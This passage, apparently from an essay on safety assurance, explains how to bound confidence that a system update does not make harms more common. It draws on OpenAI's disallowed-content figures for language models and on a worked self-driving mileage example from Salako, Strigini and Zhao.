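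The company would also have to justify its value of *c*. Littlewood and colleagues suggest using the record of past changes, though they know of no case where anyone has quantified it. OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate for language models. Over the three updates that Williams and colleagues studied, the measured rate of disallowed content rose in 14 of 27 comparisons. Some of those rises were tiny and may have been noise, but the record hardly supports 90% confidence that an update won't make a given harm more common.

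A longer clean record for the old system can even count against the new one. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider a self-driving car that moves from one city to another. The company wants 95% confidence that fatal events occur at most once in 100 million miles, and is already 90% confident that the true rate is a hundred times lower. With no record from another city, it needs about 75 million clean miles.

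A clean record in the first city can reduce the miles needed in the second, sometimes to zero. In several of the cases that Salako and colleagues worked out, the record helped most at around 500 million miles. Beyond that, more clean miles in the first city increased the number needed in the second without limit. The extra miles make the first city look almost perfectly safe, and the stated beliefs don't rule out a dangerous second city in that case. To benefit from a very long record, the company needs a limit on how much worse the new situation could be. For agents, a proven maximum weight provides that limit.
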